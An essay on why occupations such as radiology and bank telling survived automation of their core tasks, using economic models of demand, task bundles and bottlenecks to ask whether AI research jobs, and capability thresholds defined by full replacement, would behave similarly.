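# Radiology and Other Jobs That Survived Automation of Their Core Tasks, and What They Imply for AI Research Jobs

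## What it means for a job to survive automation

An occupation sometimes survives after machines take over its main task. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, yet they employed about 550,000 tellers in 2010, up from 500,000 in 1980, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016). Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have had image-reading software for years, and American hospitals are short of radiologists. Both cases bear on whether employers stop hiring people for a job once a machine can do its main task.

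### Hinton's forecast

Much of the current argument goes back to a few sentences from Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a 2016 conference in Toronto called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the edge of a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten, and added that there were plenty of radiologists already. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him making the forecast again in nearly the same words, with the same five- and ten-year estimates. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic (2024) knew people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

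Both dates have now passed, and the United States has more radiologists than in 2016, on higher pay, so Hinton's forecast appears to have failed. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would perform the diagnostic task without human intervention from his advice that medical schools and hospitals should stop training radiologists. Gans thinks the prediction was within Hinton's expertise but the advice was largely outside it. By Gans's account, nobody objected at the time, including Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other leading AI researchers who shared the stage with Hinton. Gans himself found the argument compelling then.

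Whether the advice follows from the prediction depends on questions outside computer science: what else radiologists do all day, whether someone cheaper could do it, how many more scans doctors would order at a lower price, and who is responsible for a missed tumour. There is also a smaller gap between two versions of the prediction itself. Hinton said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", which is a claim about accuracy, while Gans's version, in which nobody needs to intervene, is about how hospitals work. A program could be more accurate than radiologists for years before any hospital let it work alone.

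Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said AI would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports an email in which Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a podcast interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he added that cheaper reading leads to more scans and that he had known too little about the work. He had based his picture of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulting on a few tricky ones, but he said he did not know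 for sure whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

If Hinton was talking only about image analysis, his prediction is easier to defend, but nothing he said in 2016 showed that hospitals needed fewer trainees, as his advice assumed. He may still turn out to be right about the direction of change. In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Robert Wachter suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number reading far more images, though over several decades.

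### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation describe a job as a bundle of tasks. Employers hire for the whole bundle, even when machines take over some of the tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. The model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that every worker in an occupation must perform all of its tasks that machines do not. The paper's example is the travel expense claim. No profession exists for managing receipts, and professionals file their own claims because only the traveller knows why the expense arose.

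Most jobs consist of many tasks. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in about 900 occupations. The median occupation had 19 tasks, and the top three made up about 31% of the work on average, so a machine that could do all three would still leave more than two-thirds of a typical job to the worker.

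An invented job with only four tasks makes the vocabulary easier to fix. Suppose a seed inspector works a 40-hour week, as follows.

| Task | Times a week | Hours a week | Share of hours | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining seed samples under a lens | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Visiting farms to collect samples | 4 | 8 | 20% | 4% |
| Explaining results to growers by phone | 16 | 8 | 20% | 16% |
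| Signing certificates | 40 | 4 | 10% | 40% |

A job's *core task* is the one that takes the most time or that people know the job for. For someone who collects samples, examines them, phones growers and signs certificates, the core task is examining samples. If a camera with good software takes over that task, the other three become *residual tasks*, the parts of the job that people still do after machines have taken over others.

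Under a *task-share definition*, a job counts as automated in proportion to the share of its tasks, or of its working time, that machines can do. By this definition, the camera has automated 50% of the inspector's job if we count hours, and 25% if we count tasks, since it does one of the four. Bouquet and Sheffi's method would give about 40%. It treats every occurrence of a task as equally long, because O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to "deep work" that people do rarely and at length. In the table, farm visits lose the most weight, falling from 20% of the week to 4%.

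The same problem arises with real jobs. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, Deena Mousa cites a 2012 study that followed radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. She concludes that diagnosis is a minority of the job. A reader commented that the study counted meals and personal time as part of the working day, along with teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never do. The reader argued that without those, image reading plausibly fills most of a typical radiologist's day. The objection is fair, and the same observations can therefore put the core task above or below half of the job, depending on which activities are counted in the total.

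Under a *whole-role definition*, a job counts as automated only when a machine can do all of it, with no person in the role. By this definition, the seed inspector's job is not automated at all. The distinction matters economically. In the model of Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), a technology that covers everything a worker does, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, sharply cuts demand for labour. If the technology covers only a narrow set of tasks, workers can spend more time on the others, and demand falls less or even rises. The whole-role definition is also very hard to meet. Time reports that the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that by 2010 only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

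The tasks left after automation do not have to stay with the people who do them now. The seed company might give the phone calls to its sales staff and the farm visits to its drivers. *Prediction Machines*, a book by Gans and his co-authors, lists five roles that would remain for humans in radiology, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when a doctor has information it lacks. According to the book, the future of radiologists depends on whether they are the best people to fill those roles, rather than other specialists or some new combined profession. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) points out that a list of an occupation's tasks does not explain why those tasks form one job. In the paper's model, the forces that keep tasks together in one job can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior role that used to perform the automated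 task.

### Four meanings of "survived"

People who say a job survived automation may be talking about its headcount, its pay, its share of total employment, or whether the work still needs a person. These can move in different directions, as a few more numbers for the seed inspectors show.

Say a country has 1,000 inspectors in a workforce of one million, and they certify 40,000 samples a week. Each sample takes an inspector an hour, all tasks included. The camera cuts that to half an hour, so 500 inspectors could now handle the old volume. But certification also becomes much cheaper, so growers send in 88,000 samples a week. That takes 44,000 hours, or 1,100 inspectors.

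- Headcount has gone up by 10%.
- If the national workforce grew to 1.25 million over the same years, the inspectors' share of employment has gone down, from 0.1% to 0.088%.
- Pay depends on which task was hard to learn. If examining seeds took two years of training and the rest takes a fortnight, many more people can now apply, and pay probably falls.
- The law still requires an inspector's signature, so the work still needs a person.

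If drones then collect the samples and software handles communication with the growers, inspectors only have to sign. At six minutes a sample, 220 inspectors can sign for all 88,000, so four out of five lose their jobs. Machines now do 90% of the work, measured by the hours of the original week, but under the whole-role definition the job is no more automated than it was before cameras were introduced.

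Headcount and pay can move in opposite directions when an occupation is automated. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers transformed to a similar degree between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly easy tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people can do. Inventory clerks lost the harder tasks and kept counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Autor and Thompson concede that another plausible explanation for the fall in accounting clerks is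 that they became so productive that employers ran out of work for them. Under either explanation, whether these two jobs survived depends on whether survival is measured by headcount or by pay.

Employment share can be a misleading measure of whether a job has survived. The number of American bank tellers grew between 1980 and 2010, but their share of employment fell because the rest of the workforce grew faster, as the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes. Whether a person is still needed can also depend on a rule rather than on what machines can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Such a rule could keep a doctor in the role long after the doctor had stopped adding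 anything to the reading.

Gans takes radiology as good news for other occupations. He likens it to a canary in a coal mine, because a dead canary may have died of anything, but a live one means the air is safe. Radiology was an obvious candidate for replacement, and it is thriving. The inference is weaker than it looks because it assumes that machines have already taken over the core task, which is disputed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that the most technical part of the radiologist's job has gone away. Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* describes radiologists' objections, and the neuroradiologist Ben White thought Amodei was plainly wrong about how the field works. If doctors still read nearly every scan themselves, radiology is at most evidence about the years before machines do the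 reading, not about what happens afterward.

### Why the distinction matters for AI research

Automating AI research would affect far more people than the researchers themselves. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a company could run a great many of them at once, and AI progress might speed up sharply. This speedup is usually measured as *research acceleration*, which is how many times faster progress is with AI help than it would be without it. Several developers have committed to stronger safeguards once their systems reach a stated level of ability or effect, called a *capability threshold*, and some have defined such thresholds in terms of replacing a researcher. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice. Each of the 220 seed inspectors who only sign certificates handles ten times as many samples as an inspector did before the camera, yet no machine has replaced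 the job. A research laboratory could likewise be moving several times faster than before without meeting a threshold based on full replacement.

Whether AI research jobs could survive automation depends on why jobs like radiology lasted, and on whether the same causes operate in a laboratory. One possible cause is that radiologists, like researchers, do more than the task they are known for, and machines may be slow to take over the rest. Another is liability, since hospitals, insurers and courts want a person to answer for mistakes, and a company may want the same for an expensive or dangerous experiment. The last is demand, since doctors ordered more scans when scans became cheaper, and laboratories could likewise run more experiments if they became cheaper, leaving plenty for people to do.

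## Economic models of why a job can outlast its main task

Economists have models for two of these causes, demand and residual tasks. The models can also cover liability if we treat it as a task that the law reserves for a person. Simple arithmetic shows when each cause protects a job and when it stops.

### Demand and labour's share of cost

Employment in a job equals the labour per unit of output times the number of units sold. Automation lowers the labour per unit. If sellers pass the savings on, the price falls and customers buy more, so employment can rise or fall.

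If a new tool cuts the hours of work per unit of output by 1%, labour is the only cost, and competition makes sellers pass on the whole saving, the price also falls by 1%. The quantity demanded then rises by ε percent, where ε is the demand elasticity, and employment changes by roughly ε − 1 percent. Automation therefore adds jobs in the industry if the elasticity is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this from the equation L = D/A, where L is employment, D is the quantity demanded at the current price and A is output per worker.

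Most products have other costs too. If labour makes up a share s of the cost, a 1% cut in hours lowers the price by only s percent. Sales rise by s × ε percent, and employment grows only if

s × ε > 1

When wages are half the cost, demand elasticity has to exceed 2, and when they are a quarter of it, 4.

In the seed inspection example, the effect on jobs depends heavily on how much of a certificate's cost is inspectors' pay. After the camera halved the work per sample, growers sent in 88,000 samples a week instead of 40,000, and headcount rose from 1,000 to 1,100. If inspectors' pay is the whole cost, those numbers imply an elasticity of about 1.14. If their pay is only half the cost and growers are just as sensitive to price, the fee falls by a quarter instead of a half, growers send in about 55,500 samples, and the country needs only about 690 inspectors.

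The condition holds for small gains in productivity, but large gains require a higher elasticity of demand. If labour is half the cost and the hours per unit halve, the elasticity must be about 2.4, rather than 2, to keep headcount steady. Labour's share of the cost falls to a third as hours are cut, so each further percentage cut in hours lowers the price by a smaller percentage. The required elasticity is also higher if sellers keep part of the saving or if the machine is expensive.

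The price elasticity of demand needed for employment to grow is lower if employers can use labour in place of other inputs. *Labor Demand* (Angrist 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard formula for how much more labour employers use when wages fall. The formula also applies to automation, because a worwho produces 1% more for the same wage is in effect 1% cheaper. Employment then grows if s × ε + (1 − s) × σ > 1, where s is labour's share of costs, ε is the price elasticity of demand for the product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace one input with another. When they cannot do so at all, σ is zero and the condition becomes s × ε > 1.

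Buyers who save money on one product may also spend it on another. Albrecht (2026) points out in *You are not a horse* that Americans moved their spending toward services as manufactured goods became cheaper. That spending supports jobs, but not necessarily in the occupation that machines changed.

### Why demand growth runs out

Elastic demand may protect a job in one decade but not in the next. Bessen explains this by ranking a product's uses by their value to buyers, who buy for every use worth more than the price. In a column for VoxEU, Bessen writes that cloth was expensive in the early 19th century and the average adult owned one set of clothing. Many people wanted more clothes than they could afford, so cloth sales rose sharply as the price fell. By the middle of the 20th century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for draperies and upholstery, so further price cuts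 increased sales only a little.

The same pattern appears in a hypothetical market in which a product has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100. Labour is the only cost, at $10 an hour.

| Price | Hours per unit | Units sold | Demand elasticity | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| $50 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 250 |
| $10 | 1 | 90 | 0.11 | 90 |
| $5 | 0.5 | 95 | 0.05 | 47.5 |

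Employment nearly triples as the price falls from $90 to $50. It is back where it started when the price reaches $10, although sales have grown throughout. Bessen proves that employment also rises and then falls if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution, provided the price starts high enough and drops far enough.

He then fitted a lognormal version to American data. His estimates, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Consistent with these estimates, employment in weaving and steel grew for decades and then shrank.

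In this account, the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, and the pace of automation determines how fast. Bessen infers that where demand is elastic, faster technical change would create jobs faster. The invented market suggests a limit to this, because a productivity leap that cut the price straight from $90 to $5 would skip the years of growth and reduce the hours worked by almost half.

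Bessen limits his analysis to the ten or twenty years after he wrote because markets may be saturated by then, and because AI may eventually replace people completely in many more occupations. Demand no longer affects employment in a fully automated occupation, since selling more units creates no work for people.

### The ceiling on time saved

Labour per unit can fall only so far while people still do some of the tasks. If machines speed up a share p of the working time by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before, output per worker rises by a factor of

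1/((1 − p) + p/k)

This is Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl on how much a program gains from running on many processors at once.

| Speed-up on the automated part (k) | Half the time automated (p = 0.5) | 90% of the time automated (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.17 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 |

A worker who still does half the old job by hand can at most double their output, however fast a machine does the rest. Doubling the speed of 90% of the job helps as much as speeding up half of it tenfold. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this rule, Amdahl's law, to knowledge work. The number in its title is the share of a job that nothing can speed up. If that share is a quarter, output can rise at most fourfold.

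The share can change, because machine output often needs checking, which takes time that nobody spent before. If machines take over 90% of a job but a person then spends a tenth of the original hours checking their work, the ceiling drops from 10 to 5. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (muratbuffalo, 2026), a post about an economics paper on coding tools, reports an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review, so producing more code does very little to make up for a shortage of review. Jones and Tonetti build the same idea into a model of the whole economy. Every task in their model is essential, so total output is limited by the "weak links" and stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

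Employment can fall even if there is a limit on how much each worker can produce. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that lawyers might instead have less legal work to do, and there might be fewer of them. By Amdahl's law, automating 90% of the work lets each person produce ten times as much, so everyone keeps a full-time job only if customers buy ten times as much. If labour was the only cost and the machines are free, the price falls to a tenth and an elasticity of demand of 1 is enough. If labour was half the cost, the price falls by only 45%, and the elasticity has to be about 3.9. Few of Bessen's estimated elasticities are that high.

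### When tasks multiply

When some tasks are automated, the remaining ones can become more valuable, even though they also limit output, as Amdahl's law describes. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In this theory, one badly done step can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

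In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who has h hours and produces quality a for each hour spent on a task. With four tasks, each gets h/4 hours, and output is (ah/4)⁴. If machines do two of the tasks at quality θ, each of the other two gets h/2 hours, and output becomes θ² × (ah/2)².

Suppose a worker splits a 40-hour week evenly among four tasks, and output is the product of the quality of each task. If ten hours of work on a task produces a quality of 1, output before automation is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines take over two tasks and do them as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which doubles their quality and raises output to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the machines are only half as good as the worker, output is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. An employer could therefore gain from machines that are clearly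 worse than the worker at the tasks they take over, as long as they are more than half as good.

That conclusion assumes that twice the time brings twice the quality, which is generous. A second hour on the phone with a customer seldom helps as much as the first. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automation lowers output unless the machines are at least 71% as good as the worker. Workers must also be able to move their effort to other tasks, and *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most models of this kind assume they can do so freely. But someone hired for skill at the automated task may have little to add to the rest.

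In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating others, so judging tasks one at a time gives incomplete answers. Employers in the model may adopt several machines at once, even when the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can also rise under partial automation, because better machine work makes the remaining human tasks worth more.

The four-task worker can illustrate bundled adoption. Suppose a machine for one task costs 1.45, in units of the worker's original output, and does the task as well as the worker. Automating one task leaves 13.3 hours for each of the other three and raises output from 1 to about 2.37, a gain of 1.37 that does not cover the cost. Automating two raises output to 4, a gain of 3 for a cost of 2.90, so the employer buys two machines or none. An observer who saw no automation in such a workplace for years could easily conclude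 that the job was safe, even though a slightly better or cheaper machine would lead the employer to automate half of it at once.

Gans and Goldfarb criticise exposure indices, which score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up. Imas reports that, by the best-known index, language models could affect half or more of the tasks of roughly 19% of American workers. Gans and Goldfarb argue that adding up tasks this way overstates job losses when the tasks depend on each other. Some evidence supports this. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) cites firm-level evidence from Hampole and co-authors that fits the model of Liu and colleagues: exposure concentrated in a few tasks can raise demand for labour, even though average exposure lowers it.

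The demand condition still applies when the focus mechanism is at work. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each could make ten and customers wanted no more calculators than before, the firm would lay off nine workers, though the tenth might be very well paid.

### Jobs with many essential tasks

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, express the whole-role definition as a formula. If machines can do a share β of all tasks and a job has τ essential tasks, drawn independently, the chance that machines can do all of them is β^τ. With β at 0.95 and ten essential tasks, that chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of such jobs would still need a person. If all 19 tasks of the median American occupation were essential, the share still needing a person would be 62%.

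This protection weakens quickly as β approaches 1. When β rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the share of ten-task jobs that machines can do entirely rises from 60% to 90%. The loss of jobs may also be hard to predict from pay. In Edhan and Hellman's model, workers' total income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while income in each remaining job holds steady or rises.

Employers also have more incentive to automate a job's remaining tasks as fewer of them are left. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At one, 19 other tasks would still need a person, so the firm would get a somewhat more productive employee. At the other, it is the last task, so the firm would save the whole salary. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in jobs with many linked tasks may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

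The formula depends heavily on the tasks being independent, which is doubtful because a single general system may be able to do nearly all of them or fail at nearly all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system can do all ten tasks and a 10% chance that it is weaker and has a 50% chance of doing each one. Each task still has a 95% chance of being automatable, but the chance for the whole job is 90% instead of 60%.

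Improvement over time weakens the protection in a similar way. When engineers had to build a separate machine for each task, β rose slowly, and decades could pass between the first machine and the last in a job with many tasks. If one system gets better at every task together, β might rise from 0.5 to 0.99 within a few years. The share of ten-task jobs that machines can do entirely would then rise from one in a thousand to nine in ten over the same period, so having many tasks could delay full automation very little even if the formula held throughout.

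Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If nine tasks are certain to be automatable and the tenth has a 50% chance, the average is again 0.95, but the chance that the whole job can be automated is 0.5. If the law reserves the tenth task for a person, that chance is zero no matter how capable the machines become. The formula therefore overstates the protection of a job made up entirely of similar computer work and understates the protection of a job with a single legal or physical obstacle.

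### Chains of steps and partial automation

The models so far assume that people keep the tasks they do better than machines. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why an employer might give some of those tasks to AI anyway. It models work as a sequence of steps, and AI can carry out several in a row while a person checks only the final output. The check takes about the same effort however many steps AI has done, but a person who does a step in the middle adds another check or handover.

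Say an analyst has to fetch data, clean it and draft a report. Checking any piece of AI output takes 12 minutes, and if the output is wrong, the AI tries again without using any human time. The AI gets fetching and drafting right 95% of the time but cleaning only 80% of the time. If cleaning were the only step, the analyst should do it, because that takes ten minutes, while checking the AI's attempts would take 15 on average. If the analyst cleans and the AI does the rest, the work takes about 35 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three steps with one check at the end, it succeeds 72% of the time and the expected human time falls to under 17 minutes, so the analyst loses cleaning despite being better at it.

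This means that residual tasks protect jobs less reliably. Keeping a person on one step in the middle of a long automated process is expensive, even if no machine or other person does that step better. On the other hand, work gains less from AI when the steps suited to AI are scattered among steps that only people can do. Demirer and colleagues also find that better AI may change little for a long time and then cause an abrupt reorganisation, once long chains become reliable enough to be worth automating.

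They tested the model by combining data on tasks in American occupations with records of how people use Anthropic's AI. Steps done by AI tended to be adjacent, and AI was more likely to do the same kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. The occupational data do not list tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model put them in sequence. They found the same clustering in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence covers only which steps people hand to AI, so it cannot show what happened to anyone's job.

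Li and colleagues argue that people also stay involved because the last few percentage points of accuracy cost the most. If each halving of a system's error rate quadruples its cost, then cutting errors from 10% to about 0.6%, which takes four halvings, multiplies the cost by 256. If people handle only the cases that the machine gets wrong, this investment raises the share of work saved from 90% to just over 99%. Many employers would stop at 90% and keep some staff. In Li and colleagues' view, such partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

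One study estimated the cost of automating 420 tasks in 263 occupations with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, using a survey of 3,778 experts about the accuracy each task requires. For a firm that deploys its own system, only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks was worth automating, most of it partially. That share rises sharply when one system serves every firm with the same task, because the development cost is shared, and firms that adopt such a system usually automate most of the task. Developers of general-purpose AI models already spread their costs over millions of users. The case for lasting partial automation is therefore strongest for rare tasks with specialised data, and weak for common ones.

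Another model starts from much the same point but ends in full automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data, and the data grow with production. When tasks are complementary, capital flows toward those with the least data, because they hold back the rest. Automation keeps advancing until, in the limit, machines do everything. The O-ring model shows why a bottleneck makes the person who works there valuable, but that value also gives investors a reason to automate the bottleneck next.

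### Whether jobs break down into tasks

The models above all treat a job as a bundle of tasks, a view that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has suggested may be incomplete. In a June 2025 comment that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Narayanan observed that radiology had embraced AI and was still adding people, even though, as far as he could tell, no one had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI. As a test, he proposed that people try to divide their own jobs into well-defined tasks such that automating each of them would automate the job. He suspected that most people would say they cannot, and that the division looks plausible for other people's jobs only because outsiders miss the nuances.

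A defender of the model could reply that the list of tasks is too short. Radiologists may do things that no one has written down, such as noticing that a colleague's request makes no sense for the patient. This is reasonable, but it could explain the survival of any job, because the defender can always add another task once machines have mastered those on the list. For the model to be worth testing, someone has to name the remaining tasks beforehand and say how much time they take.

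Gans's paper on task bundling gives a better answer by modeling the boundaries of the job along with the tasks. It assumes that whoever takes over part of a job has to reconstruct what the previous person knew. An employer can avoid that extra work by giving one person the whole job, even if this means paying an expert to do simple tasks. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has standard interfaces, so that anyone can pick up its output. It can widen the job when running the machine takes knowledge that only the person in the role has. This explains some of what Narayanan noticed, because the model includes the work of reconstructing the context that connects the tasks. It gives less reason to expect the job to last in the long run, since a machine that did every task would not have to hand anything over and might keep the context better than a team of people.

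A reader of *The Last Ten Per Cent* made a stronger version of this criticism, arguing that tasks have no natural boundaries and that organisations create them by how they arrange work. If that is right, a count of τ tasks partly reflects how someone filled in a questionnaire. If each of ten tasks were split in two and the probability for each piece stayed at 0.95, the formula's answer would fall from 0.60 to 0.36 without any change in the work. Amdahl's law is less vulnerable because it uses hours instead of counting tasks, but someone still has to decide which hours belong to the automated part.

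Narayanan's premise is also open to question, because whether AI beats radiologists at every task depends on which tasks researchers have tested. A program that beats radiologists on stored images may do worse in a hospital. Albrecht adds that even a successful demonstration does not show what deployment costs once errors are included, whether customers trust the result, or whether managers know how to reorganise around it. He writes that a hospital cannot rearrange its clinical liability as fast as a chatbot demonstration can appear.

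### What the models can and cannot show

The models are most useful for catching bad inferences. Employment may or may not fall when a machine masters the core task, depending on demand and on labour's share of the cost. A job can also be insecure even after a decade of growing employment following automation. Bessen's cotton weavers and Imas's workers about to lose their last task would both have looked secure for a while.

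These models cannot provide the numbers needed to predict what will happen to a particular job. Bessen estimated his elasticities from up to two centuries of prices and sales, but for a job that AI is changing now, the relevant elasticity is at prices nobody has charged yet. Estimates of the automated share of a job can differ widely even for well-studied occupations, as the dispute over radiologists' hours shows. Gans wants forecasters to also ask what expertise the remaining tasks require, whether workers do those tasks better with the time freed up, and how firms will redesign the job, but few occupations have data on any of these questions.

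The models also don't predict when a job will end. How long residual tasks protect a job depends on how quickly machines improve at those tasks, and most of the models take that speed as given. Where tasks are complementary, pay rises for the people who work at the bottleneck, for years if machines improve slowly there but only briefly before the job ends if they improve fast.

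## Historical record: bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Economists still use bank tellers to reason about AI. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". American teller numbers held up for about three decades after the first big rollout of ATMs (cash machines), but the country has lost about 40% of its teller jobs since 2010.

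### How the machines spread

Chemical Bank opened the first American cash machine at a Long Island branch in September 1969, according to *The Money Machines* (Florian, 2004). Citibank took a larger gamble. MIT News reports that its project involved 350 branches and 1.6 million customers, and began with no real evidence that customers would keep using the machines. John Reed, who ran Citibank's consumer business, could not buy a machine that ordinary customers would find easy to use, so the bank built its own hardware and software. Citigroup's *Focus shifts to retail banking* dates the launch to 1977, at a branch in Queens. Every Citibank branch in New York was to have at least two machines by the end of that year, because Reed was promising service at any hour and expected machines to break down.

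Customers did use them. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, counts fewer than 10 million cash machine transactions in 1975, 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995. The number of machines grew fastest after that, from roughly 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, by the figures in Autor (2015), *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*

People who tell this story often cite costs of $1.07 for a transaction with a teller and 27 cents for one at a machine. Both figures come from a 1996 estimate by Gemini Consulting, shown in a chart from a 1997 hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *ATM's Cut Bank Transaction Costs*. They describe the mature technology, so they cannot have been Citibank's reason for buying it in 1977. Other estimates from the 1990s differ. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* cites 90 cents to $2 for a teller and 40 cents for a machine.

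Cheaper transactions did not always lower a bank's total costs. According to the Boston Fed article, customers withdrew money more often and demanded machines in more places, which banks then had to pay for. At Gemini's prices, four trips to the machine cost the bank slightly more than one trip to the counter. The article also cites research that found that the industry's cost per unit of output and its profits both rose in those years, perhaps because service had improved in ways that are hard to measure.

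### Fewer tellers per branch, more branches

Most later accounts of bank tellers rely on Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The branch is the product in this case, so employment holds steady only if the number of branches grows enough to offset the labour saved in each.

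By these figures, the number of urban branches did not grow enough to offset the fall in tellers per branch. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. They had 43% more, which left 93% of the original jobs. A common version starts from 21 tellers per branch, in which case banks needed about 62% more branches and kept about 89% of the jobs. Either way, urban branches employed fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988, so these figures alone are not enough to explain why the number of tellers nationwide grew.

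In the article, Bessen writes that the number of teller jobs "did not decrease" as banks rolled out the machines, but he does not claim that it grew. He bases this on a chart of national employment from 1970 to 2010, a much longer period than the 1988 to 2004 covered by the urban figures. The familiar claim that the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to about 550,000 comes from Autor and covers 1980 to 2010.

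The extra years probably explain most of the gap. Banks added staff steadily until 1989, according to Craig, so there were probably more tellers in 1988 than in 1980. Growth also resumed later, with the number of full-time tellers rising 10%, from 301,000 in 2004 to 332,000 in 2010, according to the annual series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*. If the number of urban tellers also grew 10% over those years, Bessen's 93% would become slightly more than 100%, and the 89% would become 98%.

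Branches outside the cities may also have helped sustain teller employment, though neither Bessen nor Autor gives figures for them. If urban branches employed 70% of tellers in 1988 and then lost 7% of those jobs, the other branches would have needed about 16% more tellers to keep the total unchanged.

Part-time work is a weaker explanation. It can raise the number of people in a job without adding hours, and 27% of tellers worked part time in 2010. But Bessen reports in the VoxEU column that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers, which counts part-timers in proportion to their hours, also grew after the machines became widespread.

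### From cash to selling

Bessen's other explanation is that, as machines took over dispensing cash and accepting deposits, banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, particularly small businesses, and sell them loans and other profitable services. Bankers called this "relationship banking". In the 1990s some banks dropped the word "teller". American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* lists the new titles "service associate" at Bank of Boston and "customer service representative" at BayBanks, and describes a KeyCorp sales training programme meant to reach every teller.

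This looks like the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which workers put the time they save into the tasks that remain. The change seems to have been smaller than the bankers hoped. According to the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' entry in the US government's handbook of occupations, a teller's main responsibility was still processing routine transactions accurately. The first and last duties listed were counting the cash in the drawer, though tellers also looked for customers who might want a loan or a certificate of deposit.

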